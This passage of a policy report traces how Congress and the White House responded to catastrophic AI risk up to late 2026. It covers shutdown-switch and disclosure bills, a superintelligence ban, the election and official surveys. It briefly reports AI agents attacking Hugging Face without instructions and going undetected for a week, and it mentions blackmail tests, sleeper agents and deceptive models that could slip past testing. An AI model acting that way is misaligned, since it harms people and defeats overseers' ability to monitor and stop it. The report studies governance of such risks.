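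About 70 senators also went to a classified AI briefing on July 11, 2023. The named speakers were government officials, so the briefing does not directly disprove what Silverman said, though one of them was Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Schumer called the briefing a "candid, wake up call", according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*, but Congress's attention apparently lapsed in the three years before the second wake-up call.

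The claim is more plausible for the House, which has 435 of the 535 members of Congress and had nothing like the Senate's forums. The companies briefed House committee staff in April 2026, and Stanford's annual boot camp is for aides, so a representative not on one of the few committees that questioned AI experts may well never have heard one speak. Senators' knowledge had also gone out of date. Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* notes that many of the advances experts described to them in the previous Congress were obsolete by 2026.

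Silverman's version also misstates Coxon's role. Most members had read his post or news about it, but he had not briefed them. Former OpenAI insiders had testified to senators in September 2024, so he was not the first insider to warn Congress. The bigger difference in 2026 was probably that his post went viral eight weeks before an election, so members expected voters to ask about it.

Earlier briefings could leave a member interested but uncommitted, as Kennedy's case shows. In July 2023 he was hesitant to regulate AI but had an open mind, according to NewsNation's *US Congress has briefing to discuss risks, benefits of AI*. Three years later, after seeing a company lose track of its agents for a week, he was trying to get a bill through the Senate.

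### What the bills would do

Members had proposed several quite different ways to deal with dangerous AI. This was the position in mid-September.

| Proposal | How it would work | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Developers publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review | Introduced in the House; no hearing yet |
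| AI Off Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a model, and Homeland Security can order a shutdown | Introduced in the House |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Developers build a shutdown switch and decide when to use it | One senator blocked a request to advance it |
| Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks | Developers work with government experts to test models for catastrophic risks | No published text |
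| Superintelligence ban (Sanders and Casar) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence | Announced |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | The Energy Department tests advanced models before deployment | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 |

**The FRONTIER Act** grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Trahan and Jay Obernolte released in June. They divided the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The House Science Committee approved its research and technology parts that summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Those votes were Congress's most concrete action on AI in this period. The safety provisions went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill, which the two members introduced on July 23.

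The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on disclosure. Outsiders would learn more about each model and each accident, and independent organizations would check the companies' work. Trahan said the Commerce Department would run the program "out in the open", unlike the White House's framework for reviewing models, which was still secret. An incident report would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack any sooner, because OpenAI had not noticed it. But an outside reviewer might have noticed beforehand that the agents were poorly isolated.

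Most of the opposition was to the bill's proposed three-year override of state rules on how companies develop models, including the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would then face one set of rules instead of several, but critics feared that Congress would replace strong state laws with a weaker federal one. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose California district covers much of Silicon Valley, saw more agreement on the rest of the bill. He said both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. He named cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals as his own priorities.

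**The AI Off Switch Act** responds directly to that summer's incidents. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026) lists it as the "AI Kill Switch Act". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote the bill with Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked in 2025 what red line China must not cross. Lieu told CNN that if developers could not turn off a rogue system, people might as well move to a South Pacific island and wait for the apocalypse.

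An off switch is hard to argue against, but it only helps once somebody knows to use it. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agents during the attack if it had realized what they were doing, so the bill would work best alongside a duty to monitor agents closely. A developer also cannot switch off a copy of an open model that someone else has downloaded.

The main difference between the House and Senate versions is who can decide to shut a system down. Kennedy would leave the decision to the developer, which knows the system best but loses money every hour it is off. Lieu and Moran would also let the government order a shutdown. The government could then act if a company hesitated, but this raises the Cato Institute's worry that officials might act for political reasons. Paul's objection about prescription software is easier to answer, since the House bill applies only to powerful frontier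 models.

**The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune talks** looked the most likely to produce a law. John Thune led the Senate and Cruz led its Commerce Committee. Sources told Gold (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that no other proposal had a chance of becoming law before 2027. Companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on an unpublished draft. Klobuchar said developers would have to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

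She and Cruz said the proposal targeted catastrophic risks from AI-enabled nuclear or biological threats. As they described it, the proposal with the best prospects dealt mainly with misuse by people, while the incident that had alarmed Congress involved AI agents acting without instructions. The senators may have widened the draft after September. But since 2023, members of both parties have found misuse an easier subject, because they can support action on it without taking a view on superintelligence.

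Sanders's ban would go much further. He was preparing it with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. SBS gives the bill a name that translates roughly as the Artificial Superintelligence Prohibition Act. A ban has an advantage over tests because it does not depend on catching a deceptive model. But it would have to define superintelligence precisely enough for a developer to know when to stop, although nobody has built such a system. A ban in one country might also only move the work elsewhere.

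Sanders accepted the last point. TRT Haber's *ABD'li Senatör Sanders'dan kontrolsüz süper yapay zekaya karşı uyarı* reports that he argued the United States and China would eventually have to cooperate, and compared this to Ronald Reagan's arms control talks with Mikhail Gorbachev. Inspectors looking for superintelligence would need to examine chips, data centers and training runs, and governments have much less experience with that than with counting missiles.

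### Speaker Johnson's case for waiting

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, argued against acting quickly. On September 13 he told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. He urged members not to panic and to treat AI as they had treated earlier technologies. Two days later he said the industry's talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. He thought companies that wanted to slow down could do so without the government, and he was arranging for AI executives to meet Trump at the White House.

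The case against legislating that week is partly persuasive. The House had four days left before the election, and the leading Senate proposal had no public text. Members disagreed about whether to require reports, switches, tests or a ban. A law written that week could easily have set the wrong thresholds, and Congress rarely revises a law soon after passing it.

The argument about China works best against Sanders's pause. Requiring a company to report attacks by its agents would hardly slow the company down, and Johnson did not explain how it would. His confidence in self-policing was also badly timed, since OpenAI had just taken a week to discover an attack by its own agents. Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, had a more workable version of self-policing. He wanted the industry to write its own rules first, after which Congress could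 make some of them law.

Amodei's essay weakens the claim that companies can slow down if they want to. He asked for coordination because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals. A government could solve that problem by applying the same rule to every company.

Johnson's case for patience would also have been stronger if he had used the time before September. MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* reports that in December 2025 he declined to reconvene a bipartisan House task force on AI, and that House Democrats set up their own commission. If he had reconvened it, the House could have been months into an unhurried, bipartisan review, the natural alternative to an emergency session.

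### The election and the argument over committees

On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). AI had been a significant issue in the campaign, though for many voters the issue was data centers. The day after the election Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said the party's first priority should be to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Casar agreed, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, wanted Congress to help defenders use AI to find software flaws before attackers did.

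On November 19 a bipartisan group of House members started the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, co-chaired by Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides, a California Democrat. Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) presents it as the first caucus in Congress devoted to AI safety. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). The caucus's launch statement cited the Hugging Face breach and named loss of control and catastrophic misuse as dangers.

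The caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief lawmakers soon after an AI system malfunctions. The briefings could be useful, since in September most members learned about an eight-week-old breach from the press and a resignation post. But a caucus is an informal group that can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, so its founding is better evidence of members' interest than of how they will vote.

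Democrats also argued about whether AI needed its own committee. Lieu and Bill Foster had raised the idea with Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, before the election. A select committee would have clear responsibility for AI, which Congress has split among many committees. That split was one reason no law followed the 2023 forums. Incoming committee chairs lobbied against the proposal in November to protect their jurisdiction. The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported it, saying it "would be a waste" for the member's own staff to spend time learning about AI when another committee could do it for them. A select committee might therefore build expertise among its own members and staff but leave other offices knowing less about AI.

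Senators had the same dispute. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked both candidates for majority leader to create a select committee. "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," he said, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Van Hollen, who was challenging Schumer for the job, supported a joint committee. Ron Wyden of Oregon wanted details first, and Cruz said that taking AI away from Commerce and other committees "makes no sense". On December 1 the Democrats re-elected Schumer, who had not taken a side.

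Outside groups cared more about who would chair the existing committees. More than 50 of them asked Schumer and Jeffries not to give important committees to members allied with the technology industry, as Bolden reported in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. Maria Cantwell is likely to lead Senate Commerce, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026), though no chair is official until the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. Cantwell wants independent testing and opposes a weak federal standard that overrides state laws, so the bill Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were discussing would probably have to change.

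In September, Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican co-author, had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The changes should please safety advocates who disliked the original, but Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

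In the old Congress's last weeks, members were closer to agreement on chips. After a scandal over Nvidia's business in China, Johnson and Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip sales there to the annual defense bill. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists promised investigations, and its newest entries also concerned Nvidia, along with Google's dealings with schools and government surveillance. Other Democrats had promised to look into how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

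Even a united Democratic Party could not pass a safety law by itself. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take the votes of at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, assuming every member voted and no Democrat defected.

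## What the cases share, where they differ and what explains the change

The seven cases span ten years and three presidents. The table compares them on the four levels of engagement: mention, inquiry, use and commitment.

| Case | Research involved | Who carried it | Level reached on AI risk | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House report and National Security Commission, 2016–2021 | "Concrete Problems" and a survey of AI researchers | Academics and company scientists | Use | A federal risk management framework, but no funded monitoring of milestones |
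| Senate hearings and forums, 2023–2024 | Anthropic's study of biological misuse; written arguments about loss of control | Company heads, academics, RAND and nonprofits | Use | A roadmap, but no law on frontier models |
| Briefings and fellowships, 2016–2026 | Short summaries, demonstrations and the extinction statement | Advocates, lobbyists and fellows | Mostly inquiry | Former fellows in permanent staff jobs |
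| Biden's executive order and agency tests, 2023–2026 | Scaling laws and a proposed computing threshold | White House advisers and RAND | Commitment | Government testing continues, but compulsory reports ended |
| House hearing and "AI 2027", 2025 | The blackmail test, sleeper agents and a scenario | Anthropic's head of policy and the scenario's own authors | Use | A Senate bill that defines loss of control |
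| White House and Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hacking tests by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute | Anthropic and the agencies' own testers | Commitment on hacking, use on loss of control | A voluntary, secret review of new models |
| Congress after the Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Reports by OpenAI and METR | The press and a researcher who resigned | Use | A new caucus, but no law |

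Only the executive branch reached commitment on catastrophic risk. Congress got as far as use in 2024, 2025 and 2026 but no further, although it had spent substantial sums on competing with China. In all seven cases, at least some of the evidence came from people who worked for AI companies.

### Congress, the White House and the agencies

The White House moves fastest because it needs few people to agree. Trump signed his order on frontier models less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But a later president can cancel an order just as quickly, as Trump did with Biden's.

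An official who wanted quick action on AI had good reason to go to the White House first. A bill has to get through several committees and two chambers, and in September 2026 a single senator could stop one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 25 AI-related laws that Congress passed between 2016 and 2025, and 58 AI-related federal regulations in 2025 alone, 28 of them from the Executive Office of the President. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a huge defense bill counts as one law and some of the "regulations" were orders to remove rules.

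Agencies have the best access to evidence because their staff can test models themselves. They also tended to act on risks to what they already had a duty to protect, such as banks or computer networks.

Agencies lack money. Federal grants, contracts and similar agreements related to AI totaled about $5.9 billion in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The Commerce Department's testing center has about $10 million a year, less than 0.2% of that.

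### Counting mentions and witnesses

Stanford's AI Index has tracked Congress's interest in AI for years, though what it counts has changed. The 2021 edition counted mentions of AI in legislation, committee reports and Congressional Research Service reports, and found more than three times as many in the 2019–2020 Congress as in the previous one. That growth is poor evidence of concern about AI risk because it came before ChatGPT, when the National Security Commission on AI was warning about China and few members of Congress talked about catastrophe.

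The 2026 edition counts witnesses at AI hearings instead. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022 and 131 in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's launch. In 2025 there were 102. The jump in 2023 is too large to be an accident of scheduling, but the counts don't show what the witnesses thought. Yoshua Bengio and an executive asking for cheaper electricity each count as one witness. The index sorts witnesses into twelve subject areas, none of which is catastrophic risk or loss of control.

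The mix of witnesses has changed too. Between the Congress of 2017–2018 and the one that began in 2025, industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, while government's fell from 35% to 10% and academia's from 26% to 15%. (The "other" category, which includes nonprofits, is slightly larger than industry at 38%, although Stanford calls industry the largest group.) The early percentages are based on very few witnesses. If the trend is real, officials make up a smaller share of witnesses just as some of them have begun to test models themselves.

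### Scoring every member of Congress

*What Washington Says About AGI*, an online post, tries to measure belief more directly. It used a few hundred dollars' worth of AI services to research every member of Congress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI, and GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they feared for humanity, and how much they focused on China.

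The post names 21 members of Congress who take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial quotes for another 151. The post gives no total, but Congress has 535 voting members, so the 21 are about 4% of Congress and the 151 about 28%. Excluding the 151, the 21 are 5.5% of the remaining 384 members.

The list has ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. It includes 7 of the 100 senators and 14 of the 435 representatives. The Senate's higher share would fit the idea that its forums made some difference, but the numbers are too small to establish it. The post describes seven of the 21 as mainly or only worried about losing to China, and six of those seven are Republicans. So a member can fully accept that AGI is coming and still have little interest in whether anyone could control it.

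The scores are noisy, partly because of how the author calculated them. A language model does not settle on one number but gives each possible number a probability, and the author averaged these. Suppose GPT-4o puts a 60% chance on a score of 90 and a 40% chance on a score of 30:

0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66

A reader would take a score of 66 for moderate concern, when the model was split between "very concerned" and "not very". Averaging keeps more information than a single answer would, but it can hide this kind of split. The author checked some scores by hand and found them reasonable, but admits that they vary.

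A bigger problem is that the method measures what members say in public. One commenter who works in policy warned that a politician can talk well about a danger and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The search is also incomplete, since the list omits John Kennedy, who at the May 2023 hearing raised the possibility of AI developers killing everyone. The post seems to date from the winter of 2025–26, before Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, so it is best read as a baseline.

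### Asking officials

The largest survey of officials measures their use of AI, not their concern about it. The consulting firm Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported that six in ten use AI at least once a day. The share who say AI informs their view of a topic rose from 17% in 2025 to 27%, level with experts and web searches. Axios does not explain how Penta chose the respondents.

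A rough check against the survey suggests that using AI is not enough to make people afraid of it. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use it daily, by 69% to 57%, yet the post on AGI found that most of the members who worry most about humanity's survival are Democrats. The survey also found that 42% use AI for background research on policy, so an aide's summary of the evidence on AI risk may now come from a chatbot made by one of the companies under discussion.

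The best source on concern itself is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, about a sixth of those in Congress or its support agencies. The median respondent gave a 33% probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%.

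That question doesn't specify how serious the loss of control would be, so it could cover a brief escape as well as a permanent one. Only one in four respondents put the probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10% or more. Many respondents therefore seem to expect AI to slip out of control at some point without disaster following. Even so, 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

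When asked for the top three AI threats to national security, 72% of respondents included misuse by adversaries and 39% included people gradually ceding agency to AI. Misuse also worried people more in the seven cases.

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause, funded the survey. IST says its funders do not determine its conclusions. The sample is a bigger concern. IST recruited through its own professional networks and respondents' referrals, sent 350 invitations, and paid $150 to those who finished. People who think AI matters were probably more willing to answer more than 70 questions about it. A larger sample does not correct for who chooses to reply, although IST says in the report's foreword that the sample size was meant to avoid bias in either direction. In the methods section, IST acknowledges that the survey may overrepresent people who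 care about AI policy.

*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) records that one of the survey's researchers said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, which is too low to describe as confidence. Caveats were lost in the same way in the Senate, but in this case one of the researchers dropped them.

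IST collected survey answers between April 30 and July 15, 2026, after the announcement of Mythos Preview and up to the day before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The breach therefore cannot explain the high level of concern. The Mythos announcement might explain it, but there is no earlier survey to show how much respondents' views had changed.

### What footnotes can show

Citations look like a more objective record of what officials read, but few government documents cite scholarly work. The Overton database collects documents from governments, think tanks and international bodies and detects the works they cite. In *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026) examined about 17.5 million of these documents and found that 7.7% cited any scholarly work. The share was 31% for think tanks but only 4.7% for governments. For American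 documents of all kinds it was 5%.

*Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) started instead from 18.3 million papers published between 2010 and 2019. Policy documents had cited 3.9% of them, but only 0.93% of those in mathematics and computer science. The share was even lower for conference papers, at about 0.4%, and AI researchers publish much of their main work at conferences. Policy documents had cited 6.5% of the papers from 2010 but less than 1% of those from 2019, so very few papers on AI models released last year would have been cited yet.

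This does not show that officials ignore AI research. Overton identifies cited works by looking them up in Crossref, a registry of publications, but arXiv registers its preprints elsewhere, so Overton would probably not count citations of preprints such as "Concrete Problems." Murat and colleagues also point out that officials may consult research without citing it.

The cases suggest that ranking documents by their citations can even reverse their order of importance. The White House's 2016 report has careful footnotes but led to no funded work on loss of control. Biden's 2023 order cites no papers, as is normal for an executive order, but it drew on scaling research and a proposed threshold, and it required agencies to act. Interviews with the people who drafted such texts, which Murat and colleagues suggest for future research, would reveal much more than citations do.

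### Capabilities that people could see

A good explanation of the change should predict both which officials became concerned and when. The most informative cases are those who became concerned even though their politics inclined them against it. For example, Kennedy was wary of regulation in 2023 but wanted a kill switch in 2026, and the Trump administration began by mocking AI safety but later reviewed models before release.

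Visible capabilities and incidents best explain the timing. If they drive concern, it should rise within weeks of a development that non-specialists can understand and reach people with no ties to AI safety groups. The sevenfold rise in witnesses followed ChatGPT. Treasury officials were warning banks within a week of Mythos. Kennedy and Ted Cruz, who had joked about Skynet in 2016, were alarmed after the Hugging Face breach.

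However, the capability has to be visible. GPT-3 arguably passed two of the White House's milestones in 2020, but almost nobody in government reacted, because most people never used it. AI improved a great deal between the Senate's last "Oversight of AI" hearing in September 2024 and May 2025, yet by then senators were asking mainly about electricity and chips. The election of a president who opposed AI rules explains that shift better than any technical development does.

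Some officials responded to the Hugging Face breach quite soon. By early August, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note, a House cybersecurity subcommittee had requested a briefing from OpenAI and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. But dozens of members of Congress spoke up only in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, although his resignation added no technical evidence. The breach explains why officials were ready to worry that summer, but it doesn't fully explain why so many of them spoke up in the same week.

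### Readers and advisers

If reading the research were changing officials' minds, concern should grow steadily as papers appear and be strongest among people who can understand them. *What Washington Says About AGI* offers some support. Three of the House members it describes as strongest on AI safety have technical backgrounds. Bill Foster programmed neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning.

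Sanders and Josh Hawley are also on the list, and neither has such training. Some people read a fair amount and were still not persuaded. The White House staff of 2016 had the right papers but concluded that loss of control could wait, and JD Vance read "AI 2027" but worried about China.

Knowing the science well can even make people less alarmed. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said at the launch of IST's survey that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of biological weapons. That was more agreement, Mauro quotes her as saying, than she usually finds among people who build biological AI models or have worked in a wet lab. (Only respondents with relevant expertise saw those questions, so the figure probably comes from a small group.)

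Research most clearly affected the wording of rules. The computing threshold in Biden's order and the definition of scheming in Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill would have been hard to write without research. Officials who had already decided to act for other reasons used papers to work out exactly what to do.

Outside advisers did much of that translation, and donors paid for some of it. If advisers and their funding were the main cause, the most concerned offices should be those with donor-funded fellows or close contacts. Politico named four senators with such fellows in 2023, and two of them, Blumenthal and Mike Rounds, are among the seven senators on the AGI list. That proportion is high, but all four were already leading the Senate's work on AI, which is probably why they wanted fellows.

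RAND's part in Biden's order best supports this explanation. The strongest evidence against it comes from the Trump administration, because its officials despised the network of donors and nonprofits worried about AI catastrophe, had removed much of what it had helped build, and still acted on Mythos within weeks. Advisers seem to have had the most influence under a sympathetic president, and mainly on the details.

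### Company warnings

If companies' own warnings explain the change, concern should appear when a developer has something to announce, mostly among officials the developer briefs, and the resulting policies should suit the industry. Mythos fits the predicted timing. The June 2025 hearing also fits, since Jack Clark of Anthropic had already met several of the members.

IST's respondents worried about this kind of influence. Many thought the government lacked the expertise to check what vendors told it. One wrote that the gap lets companies "shape policy in ways that prioritize profit over the public interest". The policies often did suit the companies, which got voluntary tests and an accord that lets them choose their own auditors.

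But officials who trusted the companies least were often the most worried. Sanders told their chief executives to stop developing AI, and Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI. If the companies' warnings were a sales pitch, they failed with these officials. The government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 also hurt the company that had done most to warn about AI risk. No company warning preceded the news of the Hugging Face breach.

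Outside confirmation may have mattered more than the warnings. Government testers could check Anthropic's 2026 claims about hacking, but senators in 2023 had no way to check the company's claims about biological weapons.

### Voters

A politician who follows voters should become concerned about AI risk when polls move or an election approaches. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between May 29 and June 3, 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue, so only about 2% both thought it likely and named AI.

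"Don't care" is a little unfair, since people can care about AI and still put prices and health care first. But a member of Congress who looked at those numbers in June would have seen little reward for campaigning on extinction risk. Voter pressure is therefore an unlikely explanation for that spring's executive actions. The White House also scaled back its order and kept the details of its review secret, which would be an odd choice if it were trying to win public support.

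September looks different because an election was eight weeks away. The magazine's staff had suggested in June that opinion might move quickly once the danger was no longer theoretical, which might take a crisis. Members may have guessed the same, but the poll came before the breach, so it can't show whether that was right.

### Rivalry with China

Rivalry with China can't by itself explain why concern jumped suddenly in 2023 and 2026, because the rivalry was a steady pressure throughout. Cruz raised it at the first Senate hearing on AI, in 2016, and it was the central theme of the National Security Commission.

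This explanation accounts much better for what officials concluded. It predicts that defense hawks will take powerful AI seriously and then ask for faster AI development and limits on chip exports. That describes the seven China-focused members on the AGI list, most of the House committee in June 2025, and Speaker Mike Johnson in September 2026. It also helps explain why people who accept much of the same evidence disagree sharply about what to do. A member who expects China to build superintelligence next may fear that a safety rule would make the United States lose the race.

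The White House's objection to wider access to Mythos Preview does not fit this explanation easily. But officials also wanted to keep Anthropic's models away from foreign adversaries, so rivalry may have encouraged some of the caution as well as the haste. In IST's survey, 54% of respondents thought AI would increase the risk of escalation between the two countries, which gives hawks a reason to want some restraint too.

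### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics regard the change as a mistake. They argue that officials focused on extinction risk will neglect the people AI already harms, for example through biased decisions or surveillance. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) says that predictions of doom shift the focus of governance toward speculative long-term risks. An essay in the science magazine Undark suggests that companies might like this shift because calling attention to a hypothetical threat requires far less sacrifice from them than dealing with immediate harms.

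Oldenburg and Papyshev base their argument on a close reading of three manifestos, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the investor Marc Andreessen, and the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's effects on marginalized communities. They also criticize some scholars of AI's present harms for treating those harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. Their method can show how each text narrows the choices a reader might consider, but not how legislatures responded to it.

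*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim on individuals. Hoes and Gilardi showed people news headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits, then asked what worried them. The study had 10,800 participants, according to Hoes's announcement of the paper, quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

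That is good evidence about individuals, who can worry about two things at once, but it doesn't settle the question for committees, because a morning spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on discrimination in hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as humanlike, likewise takes the experiment as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

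The political version of the objection depends on more than one claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines whether lawmakers focus on future AI, whether talk of existential risk caused that focus, and whether it could distract them from current harms. It concludes that the distraction claim is largely unsupported, since attention to immediate harms has held steady or grown.

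Congress's record mostly fits this pattern. The one notable AI safety measure it passed in this period, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, concerns intimate images, not loss of control. State legislatures enacted 150 AI-related laws in 2025, according to Stanford HAI, and the prominent ones it describes concern matters such as mental health chatbots and discrimination. In September 2026, House members used alarm about rogue agents to promote bills on training data and AI's environmental effects.

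The critics have a stronger case in the agencies. The Commerce Department's small testing center concentrates on national security, which leaves little capacity for testing whether a model treats people fairly. The center's work survived the change of president, while much of Biden's work on civil rights did not. This shows that officials can protect one kind of AI safety work and abandon another. It does not show that fear of catastrophe pushed out the civil rights work, because the new administration's hostility to that work is enough to explain the change.

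Between 2017 and 2025 the House heard 49 witnesses on national security and defense and 20 on users' risks and rights, according to Stanford's index. The index gives only totals for the whole period. Yearly figures could help show whether hearings in Congress on people's rights became rarer as hearings on catastrophe became more common.
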